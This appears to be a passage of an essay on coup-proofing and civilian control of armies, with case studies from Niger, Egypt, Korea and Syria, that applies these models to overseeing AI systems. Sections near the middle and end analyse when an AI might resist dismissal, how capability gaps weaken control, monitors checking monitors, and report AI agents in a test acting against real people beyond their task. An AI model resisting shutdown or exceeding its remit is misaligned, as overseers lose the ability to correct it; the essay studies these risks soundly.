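Amegashie distinguishes the pay needed to prevent a coup from the pay needed to get soldiers to fight a revolt, and finds that a weaker army may need higher pay than a stronger one. A one-period version of his model shows why. Suppose fighting costs the army 10 and a new regime would pay it 20. If the army's help cuts the revolt's chance of success by 50 percentage points, it will fight for a ruler who pays it 40. If its help cuts that chance by only 20 points, fighting does less to protect its income, so the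 ruler has to pay 70.

The models disagree most plainly about what happens to loyalty as a threat grows.

| Model | Effect of a growing threat |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | A lasting foreign threat makes a democracy's promises to soldiers believable, so coups become easier to prevent |
| Svolik | A mass threat at home first raises the risk of intervention, then lowers it as the army gets its way without one |
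| McMahon and Slantchev | A large threat deters coups if ruler and general agree on its size |
| Paine | Most threats leave a competent army willing to stand aside; one that endangers the whole elite makes it fight |

McMahon and Slantchev cite statistical studies that find fewer coups during wars and international crises, as their model predicts. They concede that other explanations fit too, such as soldiers at the front having less opportunity to plot. The variable that matters most in their model, disagreement about the threat, is also very hard to measure.

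Recent African coups count against McMahon and Slantchev's model. Mali's army overthrew the president in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion, and the Sahel's coups since 2020 have taken place during jihadist insurgencies. A defender of the model could say that the officers privately thought the rebels were beatable, but without evidence of what they thought, that argument could explain away almost any coup. The political scientist Michael Desch argued in 1999 that foreign threats strengthen civilian control and domestic threats weaken it, which would explain these coups more simply. McMahon and Slantchev treat the two kinds of threat alike, which is probably a mistake for the Sahel.

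The Arab uprisings of 2011 fit Paine's argument better. Egypt's army let Hosni Mubarak fall and kept its privileges. In Syria, most of the army fought for the regime, and Svolik notes that officers from the Alawi minority had reason to fear their whole community would fall with it. Tunisia is a less clear fit. Its army chief, Rachid Ammar, also refused to save the president, but Svolik attributes this to the army having few privileges to protect, which is a different reason from Paine's.

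### Dismissals that officers see coming

A general who hears a rumour of his dismissal still has his troops, but he may have none once the order takes effect. Suppose his post is worth 60 to him, retirement 10, and a coup launched today 40. If d is the chance that he will soon be dismissed, waiting is worth 60(1 − d) + 10d. He launches the coup if d exceeds 40 per cent, though he would not if his post were secure. If retirement were worth 40, no rumour of dismissal would lead him to launch one.

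Tchiani's 2023 coup against Bazoum in Niger may be such a case. Tchiani had commanded the presidential guard since 2011, and ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) reports that the guard put down a coup attempt in March 2021, two days before Bazoum took office. Bazoum's home was inside the guard's base, which made him easy to detain.

According to an account on VOA, based on 15 interviews with Nigerien security officials and politicians and with Western officials, Tchiani feared that he was next to be dismissed and was confident that other commanders would eventually fall in line. He launched the coup on 26 July. A source told Africa Confidential that the government was due to discuss changes to the guard's command the next day. Africa Confidential also suggests that the dismissal of another senior officer in April had stirred sympathy in the army, which may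 have led Tchiani to expect support. International IDEA's *Coup d'etat removes President Mohammed Bazoum* (2023) confirms that other generals eventually backed him.

Tchiani gave a different reason, telling the public that he acted to prevent the country's "gradual and inevitable demise", according to The Hindu. His junta's spokesman blamed worsening security and bad economic and social governance, according to Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger likely to increase internal and regional instability*. Both this explanation and the dismissal story come from interested parties, since officials close to Bazoum would want the coup to look selfish and its leader would want it to look patriotic, but both could be true. The timing favours the dismissal story, because a "continuing deterioration" does not explain why Tchiani chose that Wednesday. However, the date of the planned discussion comes from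 a single unnamed source.

By 2026 Tchiani was the ruler and had reason to fear his generals. Arab News' *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026) reports that state television paraded dozens of captured soldiers after the failed mutiny of 28 and 29 August. On 11 September he dismissed his army chief, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, without giving a reason, according to Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026). Africa Intelligence's *Dismissed former chief of staff General Barmou put under surveillance* (2026) then reported that Barmou was under house arrest, although he was not regarded as one of the mutiny's instigators. Deutsche Welle treated the arrest as unconfirmed.

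If the report is right, Tchiani has made both failed resistance and retirement more frightening for his generals. In the earlier formula, a general with W = 10 and L = 50 resists when his chance of success is above 40 per cent. If the parades raise L to 80 and the house arrest lowers W to −20, that threshold falls to 33 per cent. The harsher ruler is in more danger because his generals give up a worse retirement by fighting him.

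A principal can try to avoid the dangerous interval by acting without warning. In October 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka. Musharraf's subordinates seized the airport and arrested Sharif. A year earlier, Sharif had forced out the previous chief, Jehangir Karamat, without trouble. Svolik attributes the difference to Sharif's popularity, which was high after his landslide victory in 1997 but had waned by October 1999. Popularity affects q because officers who expect the public to defend a government also expect a coup against it to fail.

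In January 2012, Svolik expected Egypt's future elected leaders to test their army in the same way. Mohamed Morsi became president that June. On 12 August, a week after militants in Sinai had killed 16 soldiers and embarrassed the high command, he retired the defence minister, Field Marshal Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, and the chief of staff, Sami Anan. Both left quietly, with medals and posts as presidential advisers. Tantawi was 76, an age when a comfortable retirement is an attractive alternative to a fight. Morsi replaced him with the head of military intelligence, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. Sisi removed Morsi on 3 July 2013, after days of enormous protests.

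People still dispute both events. A member of the military council said in 2012 that Morsi had consulted Tantawi beforehand, and some analysts believe that younger generals wanted the older ones gone. If so, the army allowed the dismissals for its own reasons. Sisi's supporters describe 2013 as a popular revolution that the army joined, while his opponents say that the security services encouraged the protests. It was a coup by the definition used here, however large the crowds were. Some accounts claim that Morsi's aides had been looking for a general to replace Sisi, but the evidence is thin, so Egypt is a much weaker example than Niger of a coup set off by an expected dismissal. It shows that a successful dismissal is poor evidence of civilian control, since Sisi benefited from the dismissals and overthrew the president within eleven months.

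### When the agent has no career to protect

An AI system has no career to protect, so pensions and prison sentences mean nothing to it, and several terms of the acceptance condition lose their ordinary meaning. If officials would delete a system whether it stepped aside or resisted and failed, W and L are both zero, and the condition shrinks to 0 ≥ qV. The system would then resist whenever it had any chance of succeeding if it placed any value on keeping its authority, and would step aside however strong it was if it placed none. Government offers and threats would make no difference in either case. Control would depend on q and on V, which developers try to reduce by training systems to accept dismissal.

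That case is extreme, because a system might care about something other than its own authority. If it had learned to value keeping the power grid running, W would depend on how well it expected its successor to run the grid, just as a patriotic officer may leave more willingly if his replacement is good. The government could then make dismissal acceptable by choosing a competent successor and showing the system evidence of that competence. But the system would then be judging whether the government's reason was good enough, which gives up the principle that the government is entitled to be wrong.

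The older incentives still work on the people around the system. A company that operates a police AI has revenue to lose, and its directors may fear liability for what the system has done. A government can offer them a termination payment or limited protection from lawsuits in return for a clean handover, but they will ask whether the next government would honour the offer.

A large advantage in ability would raise q. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a coup succeeds with probability θm/(θm + 1), where θ is the agent's competence relative to the ruler's, m is the resources the agent controls, and the strength of the ruler's guard is set to 1. Because competence multiplies resources, they conclude that a ruler should hire the most able general available and limit his troops, which costs less than giving an incompetent general a large army. Applied to AI, this advice would be to use the most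 capable system and restrict what it can control.

This advice works only if the ruler knows θ, the agent's competence. To hold the agent's chance of success to 40 per cent, the ruler has to keep θm at about 0.67. If the agent is ten times as competent as the ruler thinks, θm is 6.7 and its chance is 87 per cent. With V at 100 and L at 50, the minimum offer the agent would accept to leave peacefully rises from 10 to about 80, without the ruler knowing. Generals have records and rivals who can judge them. An error of this size is easier to make about an AI system that is better than its examiners at the tasks they test. Rationing resources is also harder when the agent's main strength is planning or persuasion, which it can do with very few.

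Critics of the whole comparison argue that generals and their rulers are roughly equal in intelligence. A politician can still outwit a brilliant officer, and the officer's plot needs the help of colonels who think as well as he does. Lessons from controlling such people may not help us at all in controlling a system that can outthink everyone involved.

The usual reply is that civilians have long governed people who know far more than they do. *Managing the 'Expert Problem' in Civil-Military Relations* (Bland, 1999) takes up Samuel Huntington's view that the modern problem of civil-military relations is the relationship between the military expert and the minister. Officers have nearly all the technical and operational knowledge, and they can reinterpret the minister's policy as they carry it out. Ministers in many democracies have still dismissed officers whose work they could not have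 done themselves.

Ministers control generals who know more about war than they do, which shows that a principal need not match its agent's knowledge. But generals usually know less than ministers about elections, budgets or the law, and a minister can ask a retired general or a rival service for a second opinion. A system that surpassed people in every relevant field, including predicting what ministers will do, would leave ministers no such advantage, and their second opinions might have to come from similar systems. McMahon and Slantchev's results further weaken the argument from civilian control, because in their model coups arise precisely where the agent is better informed than the ruler about the danger they face.

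The reply therefore holds best for systems that are superior only at particular tasks and whose resources officials can restrict and check. As a system's superiority widens, q approaches 1, and the least it would accept to leave peacefully approaches V. The principal would then have to offer the agent something it values as much as the power it is giving up, unless the agent never wanted that power.

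## Monitoring and punishment

Most military disobedience stops far short of a coup. Officers who dislike a policy can delay it, leak documents that embarrass the minister, or exaggerate its cost, all while keeping their posts. A minister who can't find this out, or doesn't dare act on it, has lost part of his authority, even though no one has refused a dismissal order. *Armed Servants* (Feaver, 2003) gives the best-known account of how civilians deal with this problem. Feaver called his account agency theory and offered it as an alternative to Huntington's, which relies mainly on officers' professionalism.

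Feaver borrowed the term "shirking" from economics, and it covers any departure by the agent from what the principal asked. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's model for African countries, explains that officers who work hard towards goals civilians don't share are still shirking. Feaver asks whether the army did what civilians wanted, fully and competently, and whether civilians made the important decisions and chose which ones to leave to officers. An army that won a war by ignoring the government's limits on how to fight it would therefore have shirked.

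Officers have reasons to shirk that most employees lack. Employees rarely mind what their firm sells, but Feaver assumes that officers care about honour, autonomy and the policy itself. Soldiers may die for a policy, so their commanders prefer overwhelming force and dislike missions they think pointless. Because ministers depend on officers for advice, officers can act on these preferences before anyone gives an order. A general who wants to avoid an intervention can say that it needs 200,000 troops, and few ministers could prove that 50,000 would be enough.

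### How the game works

In Feaver's model, civilians move first by choosing how closely to monitor the military. The military then works or shirks, unsure whether civilians will notice. If civilians discover shirking, they decide whether to punish it. Most economic models of principals and agents treat punishment as automatic. Feaver drops that assumption because an army can resist punishment, and punishing a popular general can hurt a politician politically.

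His conditions are easiest to follow backwards from the last move. Whether civilians will punish depends on the political strength of the two sides. The military works as civilians direct if the punishment it expects outweighs what it would gain by getting its own way. That gain grows with the gap between what officers and civilians want. Civilians monitor intrusively if the benefit outweighs the burden. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) notes that more burdensome monitoring tends to be less intrusive, and that less intrusive monitoring catches less.

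A simplified version, which is not Feaver's own algebra, puts the military's choice in one line. The agent works if

chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × penalty ≥ gain from shirking

Suppose the chance of detection is 0.8, the penalty is 40 and the gain from shirking is 10. If punishment follows detection half the time, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 = 16, and the agent works. If punishment follows only a fifth of the time, the expected penalty is 6.4, and the agent shirks. More inspection would not change this, because even with certain detection the expected penalty would be only 8.

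| Chance of detection | Punishment needed if the gain is 10 | Punishment needed if the gain is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 50% of cases | Every case |
| 0.8 | 31% of cases | 63% of cases |
| 1.0 | 25% of cases | 50% of cases |

The government's first move, choosing how closely to monitor, depends on the same numbers. Suppose light monitoring detects shirking 30 per cent of the time and intrusive monitoring 80 per cent. Choosing intrusive over light monitoring lowers the government's payoff by 6, and shirking lowers it by 30. If the government punishes half the shirking it finds, the army shirks under light monitoring, where the expected penalty is 6, and works under intrusive monitoring, where it is 16. The government therefore monitors intrusively, accepting a loss of 6 to avoid a loss of 30. If it punishes only a fifth, the army shirks either way. The government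 may still monitor intrusively, because it can undo some of the shirking it detects. If each detection recovers 15, the extra detection recovers 7.5 on average, slightly more than the 6 lost to intrusive monitoring.

When officers don't expect punishment, they may shirk even though civilians watch them closely, and both sides complain. Feaver thinks this happened in the United States in the 1990s. Officers and politicians also disagreed widely during the Cold War, but monitoring was fairly easy and officers expected punishment, so they mostly did what civilians wanted. In Owens's summary, the disagreement then grew while the expectation of punishment fell. But Owens also writes that there was "practically no civilian oversight" under Clinton, which weakens the account. Inspectors would help a government that isn't monitoring its officers, but if it already monitors them and doesn't punish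 shirking, it needs political strength.

The formula also treats its three terms as independent, which they may not be. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* presents a model in which a heavier penalty can reduce deterrence because it narrows the range of monitoring that the authorities can sustain. An inspector who expects to find nothing has little reason to look hard. A president may also hesitate to report a small offence if the only penalty would end a career.

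### Inspectors, audits and complaints

Feaver lists ways of monitoring roughly from least to most intrusive. Civilians can delegate less, for example by writing the rules of engagement themselves. They can promise to interfere less with officers who behave well, and they can vet the people they promote. They can rely on outsiders to raise complaints, or they can send their own investigators. Finally, they can take a task back and give it to another body. Since officers value autonomy, Feaver also lists closer inspection as a punishment, along with budget cuts, forced retirement (sometimes at a lower rank), courts martial and private rebukes.

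Political scientists often classify oversight by who starts it, a distinction that McCubbins and Schwartz drew in 1984 and that the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, as in annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions and complain. The press, think tanks, conscripts and rival services can all raise alarms about an army.

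Alarms take little effort from Congress and draw on people who know far more than its staff, but they often come after the harm. The manual's example is the 2014 scandal over veterans who died while waiting for care. Congress acted after journalists and the department's inspector general had reported the delays. Alarms also need somebody who notices the problem and is free to speak, so citizens can't raise the alarm about a secret weapons programme as patients can about an appointment that never came.

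Patrols, or routine audits, don't depend on complaints, but they are better at catching repeated abuses than single ones. If auditors check 5 per cent of a unit's decisions at random, they have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one of fifty similar abuses, but only a 5 per cent chance of catching an abuse that happens once. A coup happens once, so routine audits are more useful for judging whether a commander deserves dismissal than for detecting that he is about to resist dismissal.

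Every instrument also depends on someone's cooperation. The House's first investigation of the executive examined General Arthur St Clair's 1791 defeat by a coalition of Native American tribes. George Washington decided to hand over the papers, but he concluded that a president should refuse to release papers whose disclosure would injure the public, which left the executive to judge what Congress could see. Inspectors general work inside departments and report to Congress, but the president can dismiss them, and in January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17, including the one at the Defense Department. The Senate confirms the promotion of generals and admirals, so it can block officers it distrusts. For most of 2023, one senator held up more than 400 promotions to protest an abortion policy that the officers had not made.

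A minister also needs staff who can understand what the inspectors find. *How do We Watch the Watchers?* (Pimenta, 2023) treats a defence ministry's civilian staff as a second agent alongside the military. In Brazil, where the military dominates the ministry, the minister in effect has only one agent, which may bias policy. Pimenta contrasts Brazil with France and the United States.

### When there are two principals

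Feaver's model treats civilians as a single principal. In the United States, the president and Congress share control, and most scholars expect officers to gain freedom by playing one off against the other. Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested this on three Air Force disputes and found that it did not reliably happen. In 2013 the Air Force wanted to retire its A-10 attack aircraft, expecting to save $4.2 billion by 2019. President Obama agreed, but members of Congress with A-10 bases in their states secured a law forbidding it. Divided control gave the Air Force less freedom in this case because Congress could decide the matter alone.

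The Air Force also opposed the creation of a separate Space Force, as did most of Congress at first. President Trump won Congress over, and a law created the new service in December 2019. The Air Force still had leeway in carrying out the decision, because the law was vague and set many deadlines years ahead. Harnly suggests that an order leaves an agent less leeway if it is specific, immediate, lasting and enforceable.

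An order dismissing a general is very specific and immediate, and it is easy to see whether he has left. Civilians therefore need little monitoring to know if an officer has defied a dismissal. They need much more to know if he is quietly undermining an order to reduce civilian casualties or to plan seriously for a withdrawal. The difficulty with dismissal is punishing an officer who defies it, which is the last move in Feaver's game.

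### MacArthur and Powell

In the spring of 1951, MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and wanted to extend the war to China, while President Truman wanted to limit it. In March MacArthur issued a public ultimatum to the Chinese commander just as the administration was preparing to propose talks. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House read out a letter from MacArthur criticising Truman's policy. Truman dismissed MacArthur six days later.

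Bill Clinton promised in his 1992 campaign to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed the plan in public and in private, as did the heads of the services. Clinton retreated to a compromise in July 1993, "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", which allowed gay people to serve if they kept quiet about being gay. Swain (2014) writes in *About Face* that Powell used his Gulf War popularity against "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", but the plan Powell had opposed was Clinton's original one. Powell completed his term that September.

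In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare the two cases to learn when civilians punish. They conclude that punishment depends on how much the issue matters to the civilian and whether the military supports the punishment.

| | MacArthur, 1951 | Powell, 1992 to 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Whether to risk a wider war with China | Who could serve in the armed forces |
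| Importance to the president | Central to his foreign policy | A campaign promise that ranked below the economy |
| Position of the Joint Chiefs | Supported the dismissal | Shared Powell's view |
| Result | Dismissed | No punishment, and a weaker policy |

The explanation fits both cases, but two cases are too few to test it, especially since Bessner and Lorber derived it from them. Both factors favoured punishment in 1951 and discouraged it in 1993, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered, or whether Clinton would have acted if the chiefs had backed him. It does suggest that popularity alone doesn't protect a general, since MacArthur was a national hero and Truman was a very unpopular president.

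The military can also support a punishment without agreeing with the policy. Swain notes that nearly all the army's senior field commanders in Korea resented Truman's strategy. The Joint Chiefs still endorsed MacArthur's dismissal and defended it before the Senate. Their support made Truman's decision much safer, because any officer tempted to rally to MacArthur could see that the high command would not.

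Owens follows Feaver in arguing that MacArthur's dismissal shaped officers' expectations for the rest of the Cold War, because one visible punishment made every later general assume a higher chance of being punished. On their account, Clinton's retreat, his awkward relations with the military, and a 1986 law that strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all lowered the chance of punishment that officers expected. This is plausible but hard to prove, since a general who obeyed in 1965 might have been thinking of MacArthur or might have believed that generals should obey.

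MacArthur handed over his command when Truman told him to. Feaver writes that the power to punish rests on "the willingness of the military to be punished", and he doubts that his model applies where officers lack that willingness. Agency theory therefore explains how civilians use the threat of dismissal where dismissal already works, but not why it works. *Agency Theory* objects that outsiders can punish an army that rejects its own government's right to do so, and cites the regional force that entered Lesotho in 1998 and the African Union's exclusion of Mauritania after its 2005 coup. But the coup in Mauritania was not reversed, which supports Feaver's caution.

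### Is duty just another incentive?

Many officers would find this account of their motives insulting. They would say they obey because obedience is part of the job. Jeff Donnithorne's *Four Guardians* (2018) criticises Feaver for ignoring the differences between the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, which each have their own beliefs about how to fight and what their purpose is. *Principled Agents* also argues that each service interprets ambiguous policies through its own culture. A naval officer and an army officer may carry out the same vague order differently without either acting selfishly.

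Donnithorne also objects that Feaver doesn't separate advice from execution. The distinction matters in Powell's case because he fought a plan that was not yet an order, and in January 1993 he told naval cadets that if the ban ended they would have to accept it or resign. Bessner and Lorber consider his conduct plain insubordination. By Donnithorne's reasoning, much of it was bargaining before a decision. Feaver allows officers to advise strenuously against a policy, but once civilians have decided, he prefers even "foolish working" to "enlightened shirking". A chairman who campaigns in public against an incoming president's promise is close to the line between advice and shirking, because he makes the order harder to give in the first place.

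In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, the army strategist Jim Golby praises Donnithorne's descriptions of the services but argues that a service's culture can be harmful, or wrong for the problem at hand. An officer who sincerely follows it may still defeat the government's policy. He also rejects Donnithorne's view that American officers only ask how to comply, because senior officers sometimes try to avoid missions they think unwise.

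Feaver replies that his model already includes honour among the things officers want. In the earlier example, suppose that an officer who disobeyed would lose 4 points of self-respect. His gain from shirking falls from 10 to 6, so the weak government's expected penalty of 6.4 is now just enough to deter him. Without that modest sense of duty, even perfect inspection would not have been enough. *Keeping Norms Normal* (2021) goes further, drawing on Plato, Aristotle and Polybius to argue that public honour and shame are themselves means of civilian control and that Americans have neglected them.

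The answer is convincing, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If honour can take any value, a scholar can explain any officer's obedience by assuming he had plenty of it. Feaver's model is most useful where behaviour changes with something measurable, such as the cost of monitoring or the strength of a president. The model may also overlook that a minister who punishes every objection will have obedient generals but won't hear about his mistakes. Owens, who sympathised with Donald Rumsfeld's aggressive supervision of the Pentagon in 2003, still warned that officers had begun to think dissent was unwelcome. But he classed their criticisms of the plan for postwar Iraq as shirking, and those criticisms turned out to be largely right.

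### Overseeing and punishing an AI system

In principle, an AI system can leave a fuller record than any officer. Software can log every instruction it receives, every file it opens and every command it sends, and inspectors can search the whole log instead of a sample. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. These stages roughly match the vetting, patrols and inquiries that civilians use to oversee armies.

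A log of actions doesn't show why they were taken, however. If a police system starts sending more patrols to one district, the cause may be crime reports, a flaw in its training or tampering. A minister would respond differently to each, by leaving the system alone, having it retrained or having someone arrested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports from the institute's tests that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected.

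People can't read millions of log entries, so the usual practice is to have one frontier AI agent monitor another, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The minister then has to trust the monitor. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, shows that a suitable contract can give a monitor reason to do the job properly even when nobody else sees what it observes. For example, the principal can secretly arrange some violations and reward the monitor for reporting them. Officials could similarly plant known faults in the record. The check works only if the monitor can't tell the planted faults from real ones, and it measures only how well the monitor finds faults that officials were able to invent.

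Punishment carries over less well to AI, since a system with no career to protect may be indifferent to it. If so, better inspection won't deter the system. Several measures on Feaver's list would still protect the public even then, because officials can narrow the system's tasks, watch it more closely or remove it.

Developers can also retrain an AI system, which civilian leaders could not do with a general such as MacArthur. Economists disagree about whether principals should focus on monitoring agents or on aligning their preferences, and retraining allows developers to shape an AI's preferences far more directly than has ever been possible with people. Monitoring is still necessary, because engineers can only correct faults that somebody has found and understood, and they need some way to check that the correction worked.

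Threats can still deter the people behind an AI system, but it is less clear whether the developer or the operator should be punished. The developer decides how to train and test the model, while the operator decides what it can access and what to tell it to do. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of the institute's own security tests acted against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The institute, which was the operator, paused its riskiest tests and added tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring before resuming most of the work. The burden of correction fell on the institute, although a different developer's model might have behaved differently under the same conditions.

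Divided responsibility weakens deterrence. Suppose each company would save 10 by cutting corners on safety and faces the earlier terms: a 0.8 chance of detection, punishment in half of detected cases, and a fine of 40. The expected fine of 16 keeps both careful. If investigators can prove which company was at fault in only half the cases, and otherwise fine neither, the expected fine falls to 8 and both cut corners. A legislature could restore the deterrent by making both pay whenever the cause is unclear, but a careful company would then sometimes pay for its partner's negligence, and some companies might refuse the work.

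Inspectors may also lack the power to punish. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The institute's findings can still work as a fire alarm if ministers, customers or courts act on them. The heaviest sanction a government can impose as a customer is to stop using the product, and that threat is credible only if the government can manage without it.

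Fines have a further weakness in policing and defence, where the operator is usually the state. If a court fines a police department for what its AI system did, taxpayers pay, and the officials who chose the system and ignored the warnings may lose nothing. A penalty would have to affect their own posts, pensions or promotions to change their decisions. Truman's dismissal of MacArthur influenced other generals because they could imagine themselves in his place. Dismissing a police chief for failing to supervise an AI system could influence other chiefs in the same way, but it would not influence the system itself.

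## Dividing force among rival bodies

A government can punish its generals only while they are willing to accept punishment. A ruler who doubts they would can set up a second armed body, outside the army's command, to block the army if it moves against him. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It can work even on officers who have no loyalty to the ruler and no fear of a court martial, because they would still have to overcome the second force. For the same reason, it looks suited to AI systems that may be indifferent to punishment.

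### How a ruler builds a second force

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from coups by building a second armed force alongside the regular army. The ruler recruits people with a personal tie to him, often from his own family, tribe or sect. He puts them under a commander who reports directly to him through a separate channel, so that a disloyal defence minister can't order them to stand down. He gives them the same weapons as the army, because officers planning a coup would ignore a lightly armed militia. He stations them around the capital, between the army's bases and the buildings that plotters would have to seize.

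The new force has to delay the disloyal units near the palace, and its soldiers must believe they can do it. It does not need to be able to defeat the army in a long war, because even a few hours' delay can make a coup look like a failure to units that have not yet chosen a side.

Quinlivan also argues that training regular officers well can make them less dangerous. A skilled officer who studies the guard's tanks will conclude that he needs several times their strength, so he must recruit more units. If each unit he approaches has a 5 per cent chance of informing the authorities, approaching four units carries a 19 per cent chance of exposure, and approaching twelve carries 46 per cent.

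Saudi Arabia relied heavily on where it stationed its forces. After a defence survey in 1974, the government moved the regular army to new bases near the borders and the likely invasion routes. The National Guard, which recruits from tribes that had fought for the kingdom's founder, kept its main garrisons between the army and the capital. In the late 1990s the Guard had eight brigades to the army's nine. The government also limited the fuel for air force training flights, which kept the planes' range short.

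Iraq's Republican Guard grew from a counterweight into an attacking force. It had little more than one brigade when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and Saddam Hussein drew many of its men from his home town, Tikrit. As the war dragged on, he expanded it to 28 brigades. Tikrit could not supply that many soldiers, so the guard took in capable officers and students from other communities. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard to protect the regime from its other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard. The guardianship dilemma had recurred, because a counterweight strong enough to fight Iran was also strong enough to threaten the regime.

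In Syria, Hafez al-Asad had to use some of his parallel forces against another. His brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, whose four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. Hafez fell ill in late 1983 and came to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. On 26 February 1984, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed in the capital on Hafez's side. On 30 March, Rifaat ordered his own troops into the city in force. The confrontation ended only when the brothers met and Rifaat accepted that Hafez was still in charge. Two months later, Hafez sent Rifaat to Moscow with other senior officers. The others came back, but Rifaat went on to a comfortable exile in Geneva. Hafez cut the Defense Companies down to a regular army division on ordinary pay.

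Hafez's dismissal of Rifaat is a rare recorded case of a principal removing the commander of a counterweight. Hafez could do it because he had other forces available and offered Rifaat a pleasant retirement. But Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, and all three also had overlapping secret police services and the money to reward supporters, so his cases can't show how much the parallel forces contributed to their survival.

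### Whether counterbalancing prevents coups

The political scientist Erica De Bruin looked at failures as well as successes. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories to record how security forces in 110 countries were supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). The resulting dataset, which she describes in a separate article (De Bruin 2021), lists 375 forces. The detail matters because a border guard a thousand kilometres from the capital can't stop a coup, however many soldiers it has.

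De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coup attempts are more likely to fail against rulers who counterbalance the military with other armed forces. One possible reason is that commanders of separate forces rarely meet, which makes it hard for them to plot together. Another is that soldiers in the counterbalancing forces fight the coup because they expect a junta to disband or demote them. De Bruin compared these explanations across sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that resistance by soldiers explained the outcomes better than difficulty in coordinating.

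The earlier illustration of a unit choosing sides suggests how large this effect could be. An ordinary unit obeyed the government if it put the government's chance of winning at 45 per cent or more. Suppose the general would disband a palace guard even if it helped him win, so that the guard would lose 10 from his victory instead of gaining 10. The guard would then obey the government at any estimate above 17.5 per cent. Officers in other units can work this out too, which gives them reason to raise their own estimates of the government's chances.

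Counterbalancing was not, however, associated with fewer coup attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Regular officers see a rival taking money and recruits from them, which gives them reason to act before the new force is ready.

The main example in De Bruin (2020) is Ghana, where President Kwame Nkrumah set out to enlarge his presidential guard and planned a new militia. Army officers feared that he meant to abolish the army, and in February 1966 they overthrew him while he was abroad. In a speech explaining the coup, the police commissioner complained that Nkrumah had raised a private army at a cost of more than half a million pounds a year.

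The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the kind of force a ruler creates. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, which reviews De Bruin's book, new popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Even the militias may not cause coup attempts, because rulers who sense a plot are more likely to create a militia and would face more attempts with or without it. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't exclude this explanation.

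A ruler has to weigh a lower chance that a coup succeeds against a higher chance that someone tries. Suppose a counterweight cut the success rate from 50 per cent to 35 per cent (the second figure is invented). If the chance of an attempt each year started at the average of 4 per cent, the ruler would be safer unless the counterweight raised it above 5.7 per cent.

Other researchers have reached different results. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) reviews two of their studies, Powell (2012) and Böhmelt and Pilster (2015).

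| Study | What it measured | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Paramilitary troops relative to the regular army | Fewer | Less likely |
| Powell | Number of effective military organisations | No effect | No effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Degree of counterbalancing | Fewer up to a point, then more | No relationship |
| De Bruin | Forces able to act as counterweights to the army | Not fewer, and more after a new force | Less likely |

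Much of the disagreement may come from the measures. A simple count of organisations does not distinguish a guard beside the palace from one on a distant border, so De Bruin's finding that coup attempts fail more often under counterbalancing deserves more weight than results from cruder counts. The evidence that counterbalancing deters attempts is weaker and rests mainly on Powell's measure of relative size. Gutmann, an economist whose own research found little sign that counterbalancing prevents coups, asks in a review of De Bruin's book for a comparison of the old and new measures on the same data.

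Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, is more sceptical about the strategy. Coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but the risk that a ruler would be overthrown in one at some point during his rule stayed the same, even in heavily coup-proofed autocracies. The two findings fit together if rulers lasted longer. For example, a 5 per cent yearly risk over six years and a 1 per cent yearly risk over thirty years both add up to about 26 per cent. On that reading, coup-proofing kept rulers in power for decades without ever making them safe. Albrecht finds that plotters strike just after a change of ruler, or when a ruler has stayed so long that his rule seems to be ending.

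Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best way to prevent a coup also depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers are behind it, since the two groups have different motives and opportunities. A palace guard may stop a colonel's tanks, but a chief of staff backed by the whole high command could try to win over the guard's commander before the coup begins.

Counterbalancing also weakens a country's defence. Forces that the ruler keeps apart compete for money and don't train together. Sudduth cites a study of battles between 1965 and 1999 that found that attackers that had coup-proofed more heavily than their opponents lost more soldiers for each defender they killed.

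### Sudan's counterweight goes to war

In 2013 Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, who had taken power in a coup, organised militias that had fought for him in Darfur into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The RSF answered at first to the intelligence service and later to the president. Its commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, built his own income from gold and from sending fighters abroad.

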